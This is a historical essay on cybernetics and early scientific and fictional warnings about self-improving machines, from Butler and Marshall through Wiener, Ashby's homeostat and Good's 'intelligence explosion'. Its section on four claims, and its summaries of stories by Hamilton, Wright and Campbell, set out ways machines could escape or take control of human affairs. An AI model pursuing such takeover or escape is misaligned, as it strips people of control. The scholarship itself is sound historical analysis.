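# Cybernetics and Scientists' Early Warnings about Self-Improving Machines

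## What were the warnings about, and what was cybernetics?

Since the 1860s, occasional writers have warned that machines might keep improving until people no longer controlled them. For decades the warning appeared mostly in satire and fiction. It took a scientific form after the Second World War, when mathematicians, engineers and doctors were building machines that corrected their own errors and designing others that learned. The five most important were Norbert Wiener, an American mathematician; W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist; John von Neumann, a Hungarian-born mathematician who helped design early computers; Alan Turing, the English mathematician and codebreaker; and I. J. Good, a statistician who worked under Turing during the war. All five worked in or near cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which Wiener named in a 1948 book.

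### Feedback

Cybernetics grew out of one engineering idea, feedback, which means using information about a system's results to change what it does next. Wiener (1948) gives the household thermostat as an example in *Cybernetics*. When the room is colder than the setting, the thermostat opens the damper or lets in more fuel, and when the room is too warm it does the reverse. It needs no information about the thickness of the walls or the weather. James Watt's governor regulates the speed of a steam engine in the same way. Two balls hang on rods from a shaft that the engine turns. If the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward and rise, and a linkage closes the steam valve. If the engine slows, the balls drop and the valve opens. Engineers call this negative feedback because the correction opposes what the system is already doing.

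Algebra shows why engineers want feedback. If X is the setting, the motor receives a signal Y and multiplies it by A. The device subtracts a fraction λ of the motor's output from the setting, so Y = X − λAY. Solving for Y gives X/(1 + λA), so the output, AY, is AX/(1 + λA). If λ is 0.1 and A is 100, the output is about 9.1 times X. If a heavy load then halves A to 50, the output falls only to about 8.3 times X, whereas without feedback it would halve.

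Feedback can also make a system unstable. The same formula gives an infinite value when λA equals −1, which can happen when a correction arrives so late that it pushes the same way as the error. Wiener shows that, with a pure delay, a feedback factor above 1 makes the swings grow without limit. Engineers call this hunting. On a ship, for example, the rudder overshoots, the steering engine corrects too hard, the rudder overshoots further the other way, and the mechanism eventually breaks down.

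### From gun-aiming to the nervous system

Early in the war, the strength of German aviation led many scientists to work on anti-aircraft guns. Aeroplanes now flew at an appreciable fraction of the speed of a shell, so a gunner had to aim at the place the plane would reach by the time the shell got there. Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow set out to calculate that place. A pilot under fire swerves, but he can't do so freely, because too sharp a turn knocks him out or breaks up the plane, the control surfaces take time to act, and a man under strain tends to fall back on his training. His path therefore has statistical regularities. Wiener and Bigelow treated it as a signal with known statistics and worked out which operation on its past would minimise the average squared error of the forecast.

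This work did not produce a gun. Wiener reports that the conditions of anti-aircraft fire did not justify special equipment for predicting curved flight, although government engineers used the mathematics to smooth data. The work's lasting result was a way of describing people as parts of a system, because the equations had to include the behaviour of the pilot and the gunner as well as that of the motors.

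Wiener and Bigelow came to think that voluntary movement depends on feedback. A person picks up a pencil without commanding each muscle individually; the nervous system keeps reducing the amount by which the pencil is not yet picked up. If so, a nervous system should be able to fail the way a badly adjusted steering engine does. They asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether he knew of patients who overshoot when they reach for something and then swing uncontrollably. He answered at once that he did. The condition, called purpose tremor, is often associated with injury to the cerebellum. The three published the idea in 1943.

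The idea was a good guess but unproven, and Wiener and Rosenblueth later tried to test it quantitatively. Working with cats in Mexico in 1946, they loaded a leg muscle until a tap set it contracting rhythmically. They then used the methods engineers applied to hunting to calculate the rhythm, and got about 13.9 contractions a second. The observed rates ran from 7 to 30 and were mostly between 12 and 17. Wiener called the agreement excellent, which is generous, because a figure near the middle of so wide a range is not very hard to hit, and he and Rosenblueth were still repeating the work when he wrote.

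Wiener and his circle chose the word "cybernetics" in the summer of 1947, and his book *Cybernetics* introduced it to the public the next year. The word comes from the Greek for steersman, which is also the origin, through Latin, of "governor". They chose it partly to honour the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, whose 1868 paper on governors they considered the first significant one on feedback. Von Neumann (1949) admired the book in his review but expected several students of the subject to find feedback overemphasised. He thought the freshness of the approach excused some exaggeration.

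The warnings concern machines that correct their own methods as well as their errors. Feedback alone is no cause for alarm, because a thermostat corrects the temperature but never gets better at doing so. The best settings for Wiener's predictor depended on the statistics of past flights. In the 1961 preface to his second edition, he pointed out that the same machine could gather those statistics as it worked and adjust its settings accordingly. It would then be a learning machine, one that uses experience to improve its own procedure. He wrote that the idea of such machines was as old as cybernetics itself.

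### The Macy conferences and the Ratio Club

Two groups gave cybernetics its early institutions. In New York, the Macy Foundation paid for ten conferences, all chaired by the neuropsychiatrist Warren McCulloch. *The Macy Conferences*, by the American Society for Cybernetics, dates them from March 1946 to April 1953. Some twenty regular members came from fields that seldom met. The society lists mathematicians such as Wiener and von Neumann, the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson, several psychologists and an ecologist. The conferences began under the title "Feedback Mechanisms and Circular Causal Systems in Biological and Social Systems", which changed more than once. In 1949 a newcomer, Heinz von Foerster, found the title hard to manage and proposed Wiener's word, "cybernetics", instead.

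The biophysicist Max Delbrück, whom von Neumann had wanted in the group, attended one conference and later called it "vacuous in the extreme and positively inane". Dangerous machines were not a main topic of the conferences. The philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy sorted the discussions by topic and, according to the American Society for Cybernetics, assigned seventeen to the logic machine as a model of brain and computer and at most five to robots. Participants did express anxiety about automatic machines in 1951, in a conversation that began with experiments on small groups, but Wiener and von Neumann had stopped attending by then. Ashby attended only one conference, in 1952, where he described his homeostat, a device that changes its own wiring at random until it is stable again.

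The London group was about the same size and was more closely connected to the warnings. Husbands and Holland, in *The Ratio Club* (2008), reconstruct its history from archives and interviews. John Bates, a neurologist, founded it as a dining club. It first met on 14 September 1949, in a basement of the National Hospital for Nervous Diseases, and continued to meet regularly until 1955, with a reunion in 1958. Bates admitted no professors because he feared rank would stifle argument, and he wanted people who "had Wiener's ideas before Wiener's book appeared". That phrase partly reflected national pride, but it had some basis, since Ashby had published on the nervous system as a self-correcting device in 1940, three years before Wiener and his colleagues.

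Ashby, Turing and Good were three of the club's twenty-one members. Turing spoke in December 1950 on "Educating a Digital Computer"; Good came as a guest, argued so much that he apologised afterwards, and asked to join. Earlier that year Ashby had circulated a list of discussion topics, including how to design a machine that, like the brain, "has to work out its own formulae for prediction". The three British scientists who gave the warnings therefore knew one another and argued over the same questions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had reached his view independently.

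### How artificial intelligence differed

The phrase "artificial intelligence" came later, from other people. According to the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007), McCarthy, an American mathematician and computer scientist, coined it in a 1955 proposal. He wrote the proposal with Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon to request money to bring ten men to Dartmouth College for two months in the summer of 1956. They started from the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955).

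McCarthy chose the new name partly to avoid association with cybernetics, as he explained decades later in a review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, a collection of essays by philosophers and sociologists. He thought cybernetics was misguided in concentrating on analog feedback, which uses continuously varying signals, as in a governor. He also wanted to avoid having to either accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him. In his view, the real difference was that cyberneticians built machines, while his own group wrote programs for general-purpose computers. He granted that Turing had made the case for programming in 1950, though few of the American pioneers seem to have read it in time.

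McCarthy was a party to the quarrel, and the break was less complete than he made it sound. Shannon had attended three of the Macy conferences. Husbands and Holland trace one of the Dartmouth proposal's guiding ideas, that intelligence works by building small models of reality, to Kenneth Craik, a Scottish psychologist whom most of the Ratio Club revered. The idea of self-improvement also carried over unchanged. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and his colleagues listed finding out how to make machines "improve themselves" as a research goal, with no hint of alarm in the passage.

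### Four claims that people run together

Talk of machines getting out of hand covers at least four claims, and a single author often makes several of them at once.

- People grow dependent on machines. A city that has handed its water, food and money to automatic systems cannot switch them off, however much its citizens come to dislike them.
- Machines displace people. Wiener's example is the steam shovel: no wage that a labourer with a pick could live on is low enough to compete with it.
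- Machines act too fast or too literally for anyone to control them. A computer that plays war games well, and that generals have put in charge of strategy, makes the winning move before anyone has asked what it will cost; Bynum, in *Norbert Wiener's Vision*, counts the use of such computers in military planning among Wiener's chief worries.
- Machines improve themselves. A program writes a better program-writing program, which writes a better one still.

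Only the last of these is self-improvement in the strict sense, in which a machine raises its own ability, or designs a more able successor, in steps that it or the successor can repeat. A steam shovel puts diggers out of work, people can depend on an aqueduct, and a rigid program that does exactly what its instructions say can do great harm, but none of these improves itself. Conversely, a self-improving program might stay in a laboratory and displace nobody. Learning machines are a borderline case. A predictor that tunes its own settings does get better, but only up to the best that its fixed design allows.

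People confuse the four claims partly because they can reinforce one another. A machine that keeps improving is harder to check, and people who depend on it are badly placed to stop it. Any of the four can also lead to takeover, in which machines gain effective control over human affairs. Machines could seize control by force, but people could also come to depend on them or put them in charge. A writer who feared takeover may therefore not have had self-improvement in mind. The claims also require different evidence. Employment figures, for example, are evidence about displacement but not about whether any machine has made itself more capable.

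### When the warnings came

Hardly any scientists in the early twentieth century foresaw the dangers of self-improving machines. The period before 1940 produced mainly fiction and a few speculative essays, and the scientific warnings cluster between 1948 and 1970. Earlier scientists who wanted to argue from working devices had very little to point to, because almost no machine changed its own procedure before the electronic computer.

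- 1863: Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, publishes "Darwin among the Machines", a letter that treats machines as an evolving form of life.
- 1909: The novelist E. M. Forster publishes "The Machine Stops", a story about dependence.
- 1920: Karel Čapek publishes the play *R.U.R.*, which gives the world the word "robot".
- 1943: Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow publish their paper on purpose and feedback.
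- 1946: The Macy conferences begin.
- 1948: Wiener publishes *Cybernetics*, Ashby builds the homeostat, and von Neumann lectures on machines that could build other machines.
- 1949: The Ratio Club holds its first meeting.
- 1951: Turing tells an audience to expect that machines will at some stage take control.
- 1956: The Dartmouth project meets, and Ashby publishes a design for an "intelligence-amplifier".
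- 1960: Wiener warns in the journal *Science* about machines that learn, and Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer whose program had learned to play checkers, publishes a rebuttal.
- 1965: Good argues that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion".
- 1970: Good returns to the subject in a paper on the social repercussions of computers.
- 1993: Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, predicts a "technological singularity" within thirty years.
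- 2000: Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, publishes "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*.
- 2005: The inventor Ray Kurzweil publishes *The Singularity Is Near*, which presents much the same prospect mainly as a hope.

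## Who worried about improving machines before computers existed?

Some of the earliest writing on machines that make machines was hopeful. In 1833 John Adolphus Etzler, a German inventor who had emigrated to the United States, proposed to abolish work with a few general-purpose machines that would also make copies of themselves. Only the first machines would cost anything. He assumed their number would grow tenfold each year, so one machine would become a thousand in three years. Etzler did not consider copies that differed from the originals, as Tim Taylor notes in his *Afterword* (2024) to *Rise of the Self-Replicators*, a history of self-reproducing machines he wrote with Alan Dorin of Monash University.

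Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) gave writers a reason to think about the differences between living things and machines. Within a year, the American botanist Asa Gray explained natural selection by imagining boats that could breed. Owners would keep the best boat for each use and improve it further, and the older forms would die out. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter of Taylor and Dorin's book, suggests that this was the first published comparison between the evolution of living things and that of technology. Three years after Gray, Samuel Butler reversed the comparison by asking what Darwin's theory implied about machines.

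### Butler's argument of 1863

Butler made his case in a letter to the Christchurch *Press*, which he signed "Cellarius" and which is included in his *Canterbury Pieces*. He begins by arguing that machines had changed far faster than plants and animals. The first machine was the lever, and by 1863 engineers had built the engines of the *Great Eastern*, an enormous steamship.

Butler then proposes that usefulness does for machines what natural selection does for living things, because people keep and improve the machines that serve them and let the others go. The watch, in his example, descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive clocks to extinction. He also compares the little knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe to a vestigial organ. In early pipes the knob was broad and flat, so that a smoker could rest the hot bowl on a table without marking it.

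The third step is that engineers were constantly giving machines more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which Butler expected to do for machines what intellect had done for people. He names no device, but the governor on a steam engine fits the description. He concludes that "we are ourselves creating our own successors".

Butler didn't expect the machines that succeeded humans to be cruel. People would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man", and would probably live better than before, because the machines would need people to fuel them, repair them and build new ones until machines could reproduce without help. Butler thought that day was very remote, but he saw that people were working towards it, since nothing would please them more than "a fertile union between two steam engines".

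Butler ends the letter by calling for "war to the death" against every machine. He says that readers who reply that this is impossible have admitted they are already slaves.

Butler warns that machines could take over through people's dependence on them. His machines improve from one generation to the next, but people make all the improvements, so this is not self-improvement in the strict sense. The weakest step in his argument is from self-regulation to intellect, since a governor has no plans, however well it works. The ending is also a trick, because no answer could count against it. People in 1863 could not have given up wheat either, and that did not make wheat their master. His point about motive holds despite these objections. In his story, machines can come to rule without anyone wanting them to, as long as each person wants a slightly better machine.

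### How Butler's view shifted

Butler returned to England in 1864 and was soon arguing on both sides. On 1 July 1865 a London journal, *The Reasoner*, printed "The Mechanical Creation", his expanded version of the letter. Four weeks later the *Press* printed "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly, "drunken night-thoughts"), which he had sent from London. In it he corrects "a previous correspondent of this paper", who was Butler himself, for treating machines as creatures with a future of their own.

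According to Butler's new theory, machines are limbs. Chance alters the bodies of other animals over millions of years, whereas people add parts to theirs on purpose. His examples include an umbrella, a pocket-book that holds part of its owner's memory, and a railway train, which he calls a "seven-leagued foot which five hundred may own at once". He calls a person extended in this way a "vertebrate machinate mammal". He argues that bees have an old and settled civilisation because they never learned to add limbs, while people can't settle because every invention changes their bodies.

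On this view, machines cannot overthrow people any more than a hand can overthrow its owner. The important division is between people who own many mechanical limbs and people who own few. Butler says, half joking, that someone who can afford to set a thousand horsepower in motion is a different organism from someone who commands the power of one horse.

Butler used both theories in his 1872 novel, *Erewhon*. In the preface to the revised edition, he traces its chapters on machines to the 1863 letter, and a few of their pages to a second *Press* article that took "a different point of view", evidently "Lucubratio Ebria". He also strengthens the original argument in two places in the novel.

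The first addition answers the objection that machines do not reproduce. Butler replies that a group can reproduce together. Many flowers cannot reproduce without bees, and in an ant colony only some of the ants breed. A complicated machine is more like a city than a single animal, and by 1872 almost every machine was made with the help of other machines. This is a good argument, and it means that no single machine has to be able to make a whole copy of itself.

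Butler's second addition is the economic argument that people spend enormous effort "in making machines breed better and better" because they profit from it. He now describes machines as close to parasites, living on "man's grovelling preference for his material over his spiritual interests". He also fears that if machines make the weak as capable as the strong, strength will no longer help anyone survive, and people may degenerate physically.

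It is hard to say how seriously Butler meant any of this. In a letter of 11 May 1872, he told Darwin that the takeover theory was "obviously absurd". He wrote that he had first developed it for fun and had put it in the novel to show how easily an ingenious writer can make nonsense plausible. His hidden target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), in which the theologian Joseph Butler defended Christianity by arguing from analogy. Taylor and Dorin nevertheless assume that the novel's characters speak for Butler, because the chapters grew out of his earlier essays. He had reason to play the theory down to Darwin, since some critics had taken the book as mockery of the *Origin*. But he had already argued against the theory in the *Press* seven years earlier, when he had no such reason, so he probably never held it firmly. That does not make the argument any worse, and Turing and Wiener both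 later cited him.

### Alfred Marshall's learning machine

A few years after Butler's first letter, Alfred Marshall, a young Cambridge mathematician who later helped found neoclassical economics, described a machine that could learn. He wanted to know how much of the mind could be explained mechanically. "Ye Machine", written about 1867, was the third of his four papers for the Grote Club, a small discussion society at the university. It drew on Alexander Bain's psychology, Herbert Spencer's ideas about evolution and Charles Babbage's calculating engines.

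Marshall's machine has sensors, moving parts and many wheels. Whenever two wheels turn together, the machine joins them with a light, loose band. If one of them turns again later, the band pulls the other round with it, but slips if something resists. Each repetition tightens the band. Suppose one wheel turns when the machine touches something hot and another turns when it draws back its arm. After enough burns, the first wheel will reliably turn the second, so the machine has learned an association that its maker didn't build in.

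Marshall's machine could also learn from the good or bad results of its actions. A second layer of wheels, which he called the Cerebrum, would let it run through a sequence of future events internally before it acted. In time it could learn language, arithmetic and geometry. He thought a very powerful machine of this kind might "discover laws that we have not yet attained to" and dig for coal in places where nobody had heard of any.

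He then added that the machine might build others like itself, and that accidents would make these descendants vary slightly. Those best suited to their surroundings would find fuel most easily and run longest, so natural selection would operate on them and produce "hereditary and accumulated instinct".

This goes beyond Butler in two ways. Marshall's machine learns within its own lifetime, which makes it a learning machine in the cyberneticians' later sense, and its descendants improve without a human breeder. The machines still don't design anything, because their variations are accidents. Marshall raised no alarm about this, and even suggested that selection might give the machines sympathy and a moral character.

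The paper was also a thought experiment with no working plan, and almost nobody knew of it. The Grote Club had distinguished members, including the philosopher Henry Sidgwick and the logician John Venn, but "Ye Machine" went unpublished until the scholar Tiziano Raffaelli brought it out in 1994. It shows what a clever person could think in 1867, but it could have influenced the cyberneticians only if word of it reached them privately, and Taylor and Dorin report no sign of that.

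### What the fiction added

For the next sixty years novelists and playwrights did most of the worrying. George Eliot devoted a chapter of her last book, *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879), to machines that supply, repair and reproduce themselves. The machines put unskilled workers out of a job first and the most intellectual people last, and the human race dies out. Butler suspected her of copying *Erewhon*, but she added the idea that the successors might feel nothing, leaving a planet full of delicate and complicated activity with "no consciousness there even to enjoy the silence".

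E. M. Forster, who acknowledged Butler's influence, developed the theme of dependence on machines. In "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live underground and a worldwide Machine meets all their bodily needs. It has a "mending apparatus" that repairs every fault. The Machine never turns against anyone, but civilisation collapses when the mending apparatus itself breaks down.

Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.* (1920) is about a robot revolt, but its plot depends on who controls the robots' reproduction. Robots do most of the work in the factory that makes them, while the formula for their living material stays in a safe. When they rebel and surround the factory, the people inside realise that the formula is all they have to bargain with, because without it the robots will wear out and leave no successors. But someone has already destroyed it. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018)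 surveys this literature up to the 1950s and finds that only Čapek gave much thought to people controlling how machines multiply. Most of the other writers treated the machines' rise as inevitable.

In all these works the machines copy themselves, evolve or wear out. Machines that design their own offspring appeared in the American pulp magazines of the 1920s. In Edmond Hamilton's "The Metal Giants" (1926), a partial case, an artificial brain escapes from its inventor and builds a force of giant robots. It makes them less intelligent than itself so that they can't do to it what it did to its maker. The first story to make self-design central, as far as Taylor and Dorin have found, is "Automata", which the British writer S. Fowler Wright published in *Weird Tales* in 1929. Wright extends the accelerating technology of his day far into the future. The machines stop needing people to service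 them, begin to design their successors, and finally replace the human race. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, another chapter of Taylor and Dorin's book, notes that Wright, like Butler, saw a war terrible enough to destroy the world's machinery as the only way out.

John W. Campbell, an American writer and editor, came closest to the later scientific argument. In "The Last Evolution" (1932), people and intelligent machines live together peacefully until invaders from another solar system arrive. The machines design a more intelligent machine to resist them. That machine makes a better one, and so on, until the last in the series defeats the invaders. By then, no people are left. One of the last two humans consoles himself that the machines will not need thousands of years for each advance, because their kind "overnight leaps ahead to new heights".

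In Campbell's "The Machine" (1935), a humanlike race sets a thinking machine the task of making better versions of itself. The self-improvement works as intended, but the final version looks after its makers so well that they become dependent on it, lose their intelligence and begin to worship it. The machine then leaves the planet to let them recover.

Wiener taught Campbell at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but nothing in Taylor and Dorin's account suggests that either man got the idea of self-improving machines from the other.

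The stories' writers assume that a machine can design something better than itself, but none explains how. In 1891, the American writer Wilford Hall had already denied that this was possible, in an article defending divine creation. He wrote that no inventor builds a machine and expects it to produce inventions more complex than itself.

### J. D. Bernal

The most substantial scientific speculation from the period is *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929) by John Desmond Bernal. Bernal was a British pioneer in the study of crystal structure who later supervised two future Nobel laureates. The book is about how people might overcome the limits of nature, their bodies and their psychology.

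Bernal proposed overcoming the first limit with hollow globes in space, about ten miles across, each with twenty or thirty thousand inhabitants. A globe would capture sunlight and meteoric matter, repair its own skin and recycle all its waste. It would also build other globes, and Bernal suggested three ways it could do this. He thought the most likely was that a new globe would grow against the outside of the old one until it could survive alone. As the globes multiplied, they would become different from one another and compete for sunlight and raw material until some left the solar system.

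These globes reproduce, vary and compete, as Marshall's machines do, but they are human colonies. Their differences come partly from the colonists, and people remain in charge. Bernal treated the body similarly, expecting people to replace their organs with artificial ones bit by bit. "Normal man is an evolutionary dead end," he wrote, and mechanical man would continue the evolutionary line. This is close to Butler's 1865 view of machines as limbs and far from his view in 1863.

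Bernal briefly considered artificial life that might develop on its own. He thought that people would make such life but keep it "ancillary to human activity", and would let it evolve freely only in experiments. He did not explain how they would restrict it. The obstacle that concerned him was the "distaste and hatred" that mechanisation had already aroused. He allowed that people might instead choose a simpler life closer to nature, or that the species might split, with one branch taking each path. He did not describe a future in which a machine escapes human control.

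### Did scientists or engineers of the time share the fear?

Taylor and Dorin write that self-reproducing and evolving machines attracted increasing interest from scientists in the early 1900s. Their own findings support this only weakly. Apart from Bernal, they name three scientists who touched on the subject between 1900 and 1940, all of them in footnotes:

- Wilhelm Ostwald, a German chemist and Nobel laureate, argued in 1910 that machines and organisms both convert energy and both evolve towards greater efficiency. The only response that Taylor and Dorin could find came from a Theosophist newsletter, which objected that machines evolve only because people consciously select them.
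- Raymond Pearl, an American biologist, remarked in 1922 that a sufficiently skilled maker could improve on the human body, if he first learned to build "self-regulating and self-reproducing machines". His point was that evolution is a sloppy workman.
- L. L. Whyte, a Scottish physicist, wrote in 1927 about creating synthetic life from chemicals. He held that higher intelligence would have to evolve because nobody could design it, and he proposed an international institute to supervise the work.

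None of the three was warning anybody, and Whyte wanted to get started. No engineer appears on the list. The best-known public figure to take up the theme was a politician, Winston Churchill, who referred to *R.U.R.* in his 1931 essay "Fifty Years Hence". He thought mankind was "moving too fast to stop", but he feared that science would outrun mercy and pity, not that machines would improve themselves.

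A separate search had much the same result. In a 2012 blog post, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, lukeprog compiled a timeline of arguments that artificial intelligence could bring catastrophe. It goes from Butler in 1863 to Čapek's play, mentions Campbell in passing, and then has nothing new until a story from 1947. The first scientist on it is von Neumann, in 1948. The timeline is incomplete, as lukeprog says, and he was looking for the origins of ideas that interested people in 2012, so he could easily have overlooked a warning in an unfamiliar form.

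No named scientist or engineer is yet known to have warned of machine self-improvement between 1900 and 1940, but one may still be found. Taylor and Dorin searched mainly in English and acknowledge that they may have missed works in other languages. After the book came out, Taylor learned of *Voyage to Faremido*, a 1916 Hungarian novel by Frigyes Karinthy in which intelligent machines build one another in a vast factory, four years before *R.U.R.* A scientist who worried about a single machine that kept improving its own methods without reproducing would also have fallen outside their survey, which covered reproducing machines. Still, Taylor's additions for those four decades are all works of fiction, and Taylor reports no scientist from the period whom the book had overlooked.

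Long timescales help explain why the scientists who did consider the subject were calm about it. They took their idea of improvement from biology, where it comes from selection over many generations. Even Butler expected people to become the inferior race only "in the course of ages". Whyte's estimates of how long artificial evolution would take went as high as a million years, for the intelligence of a mammal. A danger that distant gave nobody a reason to act. Only a machine that could improve within its own working life would have made the danger urgent, and Marshall's design for one was still unpublished.

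## How could a machine do better than its designer?

In 1891 Wilford Hall denied that a machine could produce anything more complex than itself. This was an old objection, and its best-known version comes from the English mathematician Ada Lovelace. In 1843 she published notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine could not originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. In its general form, the Lovelace objection is that a machine can produce only what its maker put into it.

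Anyone who warned about self-improving machines had to answer the objection that no machine can be more capable than its maker. If that were true, a machine could not design one better than itself, and self-improvement could never begin. Warnings about dependence and displacement did not need an answer, because they did not require a machine to be cleverer than its designer.

Ross Ashby spent years on his answer, first building a device and then generalising from it. He worked in psychiatric hospitals and began his research as a private pastime, in notebooks that eventually ran to 7,189 pages. By 1936, according to the British Library (2016), he had conceived of a machine that would adapt as a brain does. *The Thinking Machine* (Haug, 2016) dates the first notebook entry on what became the homeostat to 19 November 1946. Ashby demonstrated the finished device in Bristol on 1 May 1948.

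### The homeostat

Ashby explained the homeostat in "The Electronic Brain", an article that Radio-Electronics (1949) reprinted from a British journal. He pointed out that feedback corrects errors only if it has the right sign. With the wrong sign, a radar-controlled gun that uses feedback to correct its aim will shoot as wide as it can. An engineer sets the sign for a gun, and natural selection has set it for an insect, but a kitten has to find it out for itself. At first the kitten may shrink from a saucer of milk and run towards a fire, and only experience teaches it to approach red meat and avoid red embers. Ashby concluded that a mammal's brain must "work out an essential part of its own wiring". He built the homeostat to show that a machine could do this too.

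Ashby built the homeostat's four identical units from military surplus parts. Each unit had a magnet that could swing to either side like a compass needle. A wire on the magnet dipped into a trough of water with an electrode at each end, so the voltage it picked up depended on the magnet's position. That voltage controlled the unit's output current, which was zero when the magnet was central. The current passed through coils around all four magnets, including the unit's own. When one magnet moved, the change in current pushed all four, and their movements changed the currents again.

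The result depended on the direction and strength of these connections. With some settings, the magnets came back to the centre whenever somebody pushed one aside. With others, each movement made the next one larger, and the magnets moved further and further from the centre.

An operator could choose the settings by hand, or the machine could change them itself. Each unit had a rotary switch with 25 positions, which Ashby had wired using values from a published table of random numbers. If a magnet strayed so far that its unit's current passed a fixed limit, a relay moved that unit's switch to the next position. If the new wiring also failed, the switch moved again. Once all four magnets stayed near the centre, no relay closed, and the machine kept that wiring.

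Four switches with 25 positions each allow 25 × 25 × 25 × 25 combinations, or 390,625. In 1949 Time magazine gave this as the number of "possible ways out of discomfort", which is misleading because some combinations make the magnets run away. In 1956 Ashby put the number at about 300,000 without explaining the difference. The exact number doesn't affect his argument, which rests on the fact that he had not chosen the combination at which the machine stopped and could not have named it beforehand. He had supplied a random assortment and a test for rejecting the bad ones.

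In one demonstration, Ashby set two of the machine's units by hand to represent an environment and left the other two, representing a nervous system, to adapt to it. When he changed the environment, the adapting units dropped their old wiring and found a new combination that worked. His colleagues then tried to confuse the machine. They reversed a connection, turned a magnet round, put bars across the troughs so that the magnets could swing only one way, and tied two magnets together with a glass fibre. Each time, the machine found a stable arrangement again. These trials are better evidence than the planned demonstration because Ashby had not designed the machine to handle some of these kinds of changes.

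Ashby did not think he had built a brain. He wrote that the homeostat was "too larval" and had to destroy each adaptation to make room for the next, like a child who could learn two times three only by forgetting two times two. He expected more units and some small alterations to fix this. More seriously, the homeostat's hundredth search was as blind as its first, so it learned only in the most basic sense, and its improvements could not build on one another.

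Time reported Ashby's view that the homeostat thinks, since it acts on its own when its situation changes, and added that a seesaw, a compass needle and a sunflower do as much. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because the homeostat could recover from a reversed magnet, while a compass needle magnetised the wrong way round will always point south. Ashby called the machine's ability to restore its own stability by rewiring itself "ultrastability". According to Haug, Wiener thought this idea "one of the great philosophical contributions of the present day".

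### Intelligence as selection

Ashby (1956) set out the general argument in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*. He began by complaining that people had built a civilisation too complicated for them to understand. Ashby argued that looking for a genius to run it would not help, because intelligence tests found few people with an IQ above 150 and nobody above 200. The Romans had faced a similar shortage of physical strength. They could have tried to breed stronger slaves, but the shortage ended only when James Watt and others drew on power from outside the human body. A workman in Ashby's day could use a thousand horsepower, about ten thousand times what his muscles could supply.

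Ashby wanted an intelligence amplifier, a machine that would make better selections among possible answers than its designer could. He wrote that, with the same ratio of amplification, its user would have an IQ of a million. That figure means little, because an IQ score ranks a person against other people rather than measuring a quantity that a machine could multiply.

Ashby's central claim is that producing answers is easy and that intelligence consists in choosing among them. His example is the equation cos²x + sin²x = 1, which has 13 symbols. If each symbol could be any of 50, the equation is one of about 2⁷³ possible strings, so 73 binary digits are enough to encode it. Ashby then imagined reading the collisions of air molecules as a code, with a left turn as one digit and a right turn as the other. By his calculation, the collisions in one cubic centimetre of air produce the code for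 the equation more than a hundred thousand times a second. A doodling child might also write the equation by accident, but he would just as readily write that the sum is 2, so he is no mathematician. As he learns mathematics, he produces fewer equations, and more of them are right.

If intelligence is selection, the Lovelace objection is that a machine can select only what its designer made it to select, and "it can do no more than he can". Ashby stated the objection in this form, without naming Lovelace, and thought it plausible enough to need a careful answer.

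He compared it with something a medieval engineer might have said about levers and pulleys, that no machine worked by a man can give out more work than he puts in. Yet a stoker with a shovel keeps a whole factory running. He doesn't break the law of conservation of energy, because the process has two stages: he uses a little energy to lift coal into the furnace, and the coal then releases a great deal of its own. Similarly, a designer could use a small amount of selection to set up something that would do much more. Gardeners do this when they choose a sieve and let it separate the stones from the soil, and company directors do it when they appoint a personnel manager to choose the staff.

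Ashby used a telephone call to quantify the idea. He measured selection in bits. A choice between two equally likely options is one bit, and each doubling of the options adds another. Suppose he needs a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green is a one-bit selection. His secretary then looks up Green's number in a directory of 50,000, which is a 15.6-bit selection because 2^15.6 is about 50,000. Both have selected Green, but the secretary selected from a much larger set, so a one-bit selection has led to a 15.6-bit one.

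The example proves less than it seems to. The secretary can find one number among 50,000 only because the telephone company has already matched the numbers to names in a directory. A machine with a new problem has no such directory, so it must get the equivalent information another way. Ashby's method was trial and error, as in the homeostat.

His main example was a social and economic problem. The designer first states what he wants: fewer than 100,000 people unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week, and an income of more than £500 a year for every family. The machine then has to find a form of society that meets all three conditions among a vast number that do not.

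To do this, the designer couples the economy, which Ashby called X, to a solving machine, S, that can rest only when it receives information that X has met the conditions. Until then, S keeps disturbing X, so an arrangement of society that fails the conditions cannot last. Ashby described this as a power of veto, because the combined system can settle only in a state in which both parts can rest. In the homeostat, the connections and magnets correspond to X, and the relays and switches to S.

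A critic could reply that all the trials still come from S, and therefore from the man who built it. Ashby's answer was to connect S to a source of random variation, such as a noisy vacuum tube. The noise would supply the possibilities, and S would only have to block the noise once a solution appeared. In the homeostat, the table of random numbers had supplied the possibilities.

He also used set theory to give a short proof that any state in which the combined system settles permanently must satisfy the designer's condition, because S would otherwise have disturbed it again. The proof does not show that the system will ever settle. If no society can meet the three conditions, the machine will go on disturbing the economy indefinitely.

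### Where the extra design comes from

Ashby had already used chess to ask how a machine could surpass its maker. In the Radio-Electronics article, he contrasted two kinds of chess-playing machine. One was an ordinary electronic computer of the time, which he called a "slave-brain". It could not analyse most positions to the end of the game, so it would need rules from its designer for judging them. Ashby concluded that its strategy could match the designer's but not surpass it, and that its thousandth game would be no better than its first.

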